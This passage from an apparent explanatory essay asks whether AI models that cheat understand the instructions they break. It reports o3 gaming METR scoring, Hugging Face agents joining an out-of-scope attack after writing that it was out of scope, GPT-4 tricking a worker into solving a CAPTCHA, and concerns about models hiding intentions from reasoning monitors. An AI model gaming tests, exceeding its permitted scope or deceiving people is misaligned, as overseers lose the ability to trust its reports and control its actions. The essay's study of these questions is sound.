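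This explanation fits o3's behaviour well, since it cheated far more where it could see how the scoring worked. Training models to reason by rewarding their results also tends to make them exploit scoring more often. The explanation fits the Hugging Face agents less well, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One of these agents had decided that it would probably fail anyway. Others were more reluctant, and training to collaborate may better explain what they did.

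A reward for cheating would explain only why a model cheats, which it could do whether or not it understood the instruction.

A second explanation is that o3's answers to METR had little to do with how it behaved during the task. When METR asked its question, o3 could read a record of the whole run, and the wording of the question was a hint that something was wrong. Judging that record is much like judging another model's work. Post-training may teach a model to disapprove of cheating in conversation while rewarding it for cheating on tasks, and the disapproval may not affect how it behaves on tasks.

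A tester could check this by asking the same question after honest runs. If o3 also said no after half of those, its ten answers would be much weaker evidence. Asking before the run would be even better, because the model couldn't base its answer on what it had done.

The reasoning that the Hugging Face agents and GPT-6 Astra wrote is harder to dismiss in this way, because they wrote it while deciding what to do. But written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produced an action. In some experiments, models used a hint about the right answer to a question without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

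Some of the cheating may also be due to ambiguous instructions. A model that is told to make a program as fast as possible, and can see that its score depends on a timer, might treat the task as a contest where any trick is fair. A hacking test makes that reading even more likely. METR thinks the wording of a task can affect cheating rates, which lends this explanation some support.

Testers can estimate how much of the cheating is due to ambiguous instructions by making the instructions more explicit and measuring how much the cheating falls. On the task where METR tried this with o3, most of the cheating remained. Ambiguity also can't explain much of the cheating in ExploitGym, where the instructions named the one flaw the model was allowed to exploit.

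### Washoe's water bird

The last explanation is that "knowing" is the wrong word for what happens in these models. Researchers have made this kind of mistake before. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By the late 1970s many researchers thought apes were close to mastering language.

The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. A chimpanzee that signed almost at random until it got a treat would have behaved in much the same way.

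Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, has repeated these mistakes. They criticise its reliance on anecdotes, its lack of control conditions and clear theories, and its use of words like "pretending" that assume what the experiments are supposed to show. GPT-4 had a researcher's help in one widely repeated story, in which it decided to hire a human worker online and tricked the worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. The researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

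Their standard for deception requires a system to give someone false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. An inaccurate report from GPT-6.1 Astra therefore isn't deception unless the model had the facts right. Anuraag Gupta's agent told him it had lost his files when it apparently hadn't, and it was most likely mistaken.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to the claim that models know when someone is testing them, because it rests on evidence that models can tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. They compare this with an image classifier, which can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, o3 could have recognised cheating in a finished record without having represented its own action as cheating at the time.

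Their criticisms don't apply equally to all the later evidence. METR's 2025 report gives rates and includes results for different instructions, so it doesn't depend on a few striking cases. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into an attack, although OpenAI had given them hacking tasks, many of them impossible. But the quotations in the report come from an enormous collection, which makes it easy to find striking examples like the "water bird".

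The report's counts are more informative. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. This figure doesn't show how many recognised that the attack was out of scope. The investigators would also need to count how many of those agents described it that way before joining. They could compare this with how often agents wrote the same about permitted work.

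### A key that opens nothing

Researchers can compare a model's behaviour with its internal states to avoid relying on the model's own account. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They drew mazes and open grids in text and told the model to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The model could always see the whole grid.

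The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid. Its behaviour therefore seemed to depend on the task rather than on accidental features of the layout. But a wrong move could still mean either that the model wasn't heading for the goal or that it was mistaken about the grid.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Their better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. For each move, they worked out the best choice on this reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map.

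Many of the failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches would happen by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good. The figure also ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in mazes.

Another experiment comes closer to the cheating cases. When the model needed a key to open a locked door in its way, it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, this is a harmless case of training pulling a model away from an instruction, but they didn't test whether the model represented the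 key as useless while moving towards it.

They also couldn't establish that the model used the map. Editing one layer at the positions they had probed didn't change the model's moves. Edits worked only when they covered all layers at once and certain parts of the text. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Othello-GPT, where edits to the internal board changed the moves as expected.

The probe's accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from about 75% to 60%, after the model had written out its reasoning, while the next move became easier to predict. A tester looking for a model's representation of a rule should therefore check before the model reasons as well as just before it acts.

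### What would show that it understood

Behaviour alone can set a minimum. Suppose testers tell a model not to read the file that contains the answers, and it reads the file in 60% of runs. Before the task, they ask fresh copies which actions the instruction forbids, and 2% get this wrong. Since misunderstanding can account for at most those 2% of runs,

P(understood and disobeyed) ≥ P(disobeyed) − P(misunderstood) = 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58

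This assumes that a model that can answer the question also understands the instruction when it acts. Anyone who thinks that answering is a separate performance will reject that assumption, so the testers need evidence from the run itself. A convincing demonstration would meet four conditions:

1. The instruction is explicit, and the model still has it available when it acts.
2. The model is able to comply, even if that means stopping and saying that it can't do the task.
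3. Before acting, it correctly sorts new examples of permitted and forbidden actions.
4. While acting, it has an internal state that separates the two, and editing that state changes its behaviour in the expected way.

For example, the testers could edit the state so that it represents reading the answer file as permitted. If the model had been hiding the action because it recognised it as forbidden, it should now stop hiding it. If it still reads the file just as often, the rule had been affecting whether it hid the action but not whether it took it.

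None of the evidence about o3, the Hugging Face agents or the two Astra models meets all four conditions. The Hugging Face agents had an explicit rule and could have reported that their tasks were impossible. They and GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote that an action was out of scope before taking it, which partly meets the third condition. This is hard to explain as ordinary misunderstanding, at least if "understand" means an ability, so clearer instructions alone probably won't prevent such behaviour. But the published evidence doesn't include the kind of internal experiment the fourth condition requires.

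Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against it, because doing so could teach models to hide their intentions. If future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Probes might help to tell whether the behaviour had changed, but outside researchers can't use them without access to the models. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the internal model responsible for most of the attack and closed the model even to its own researchers.
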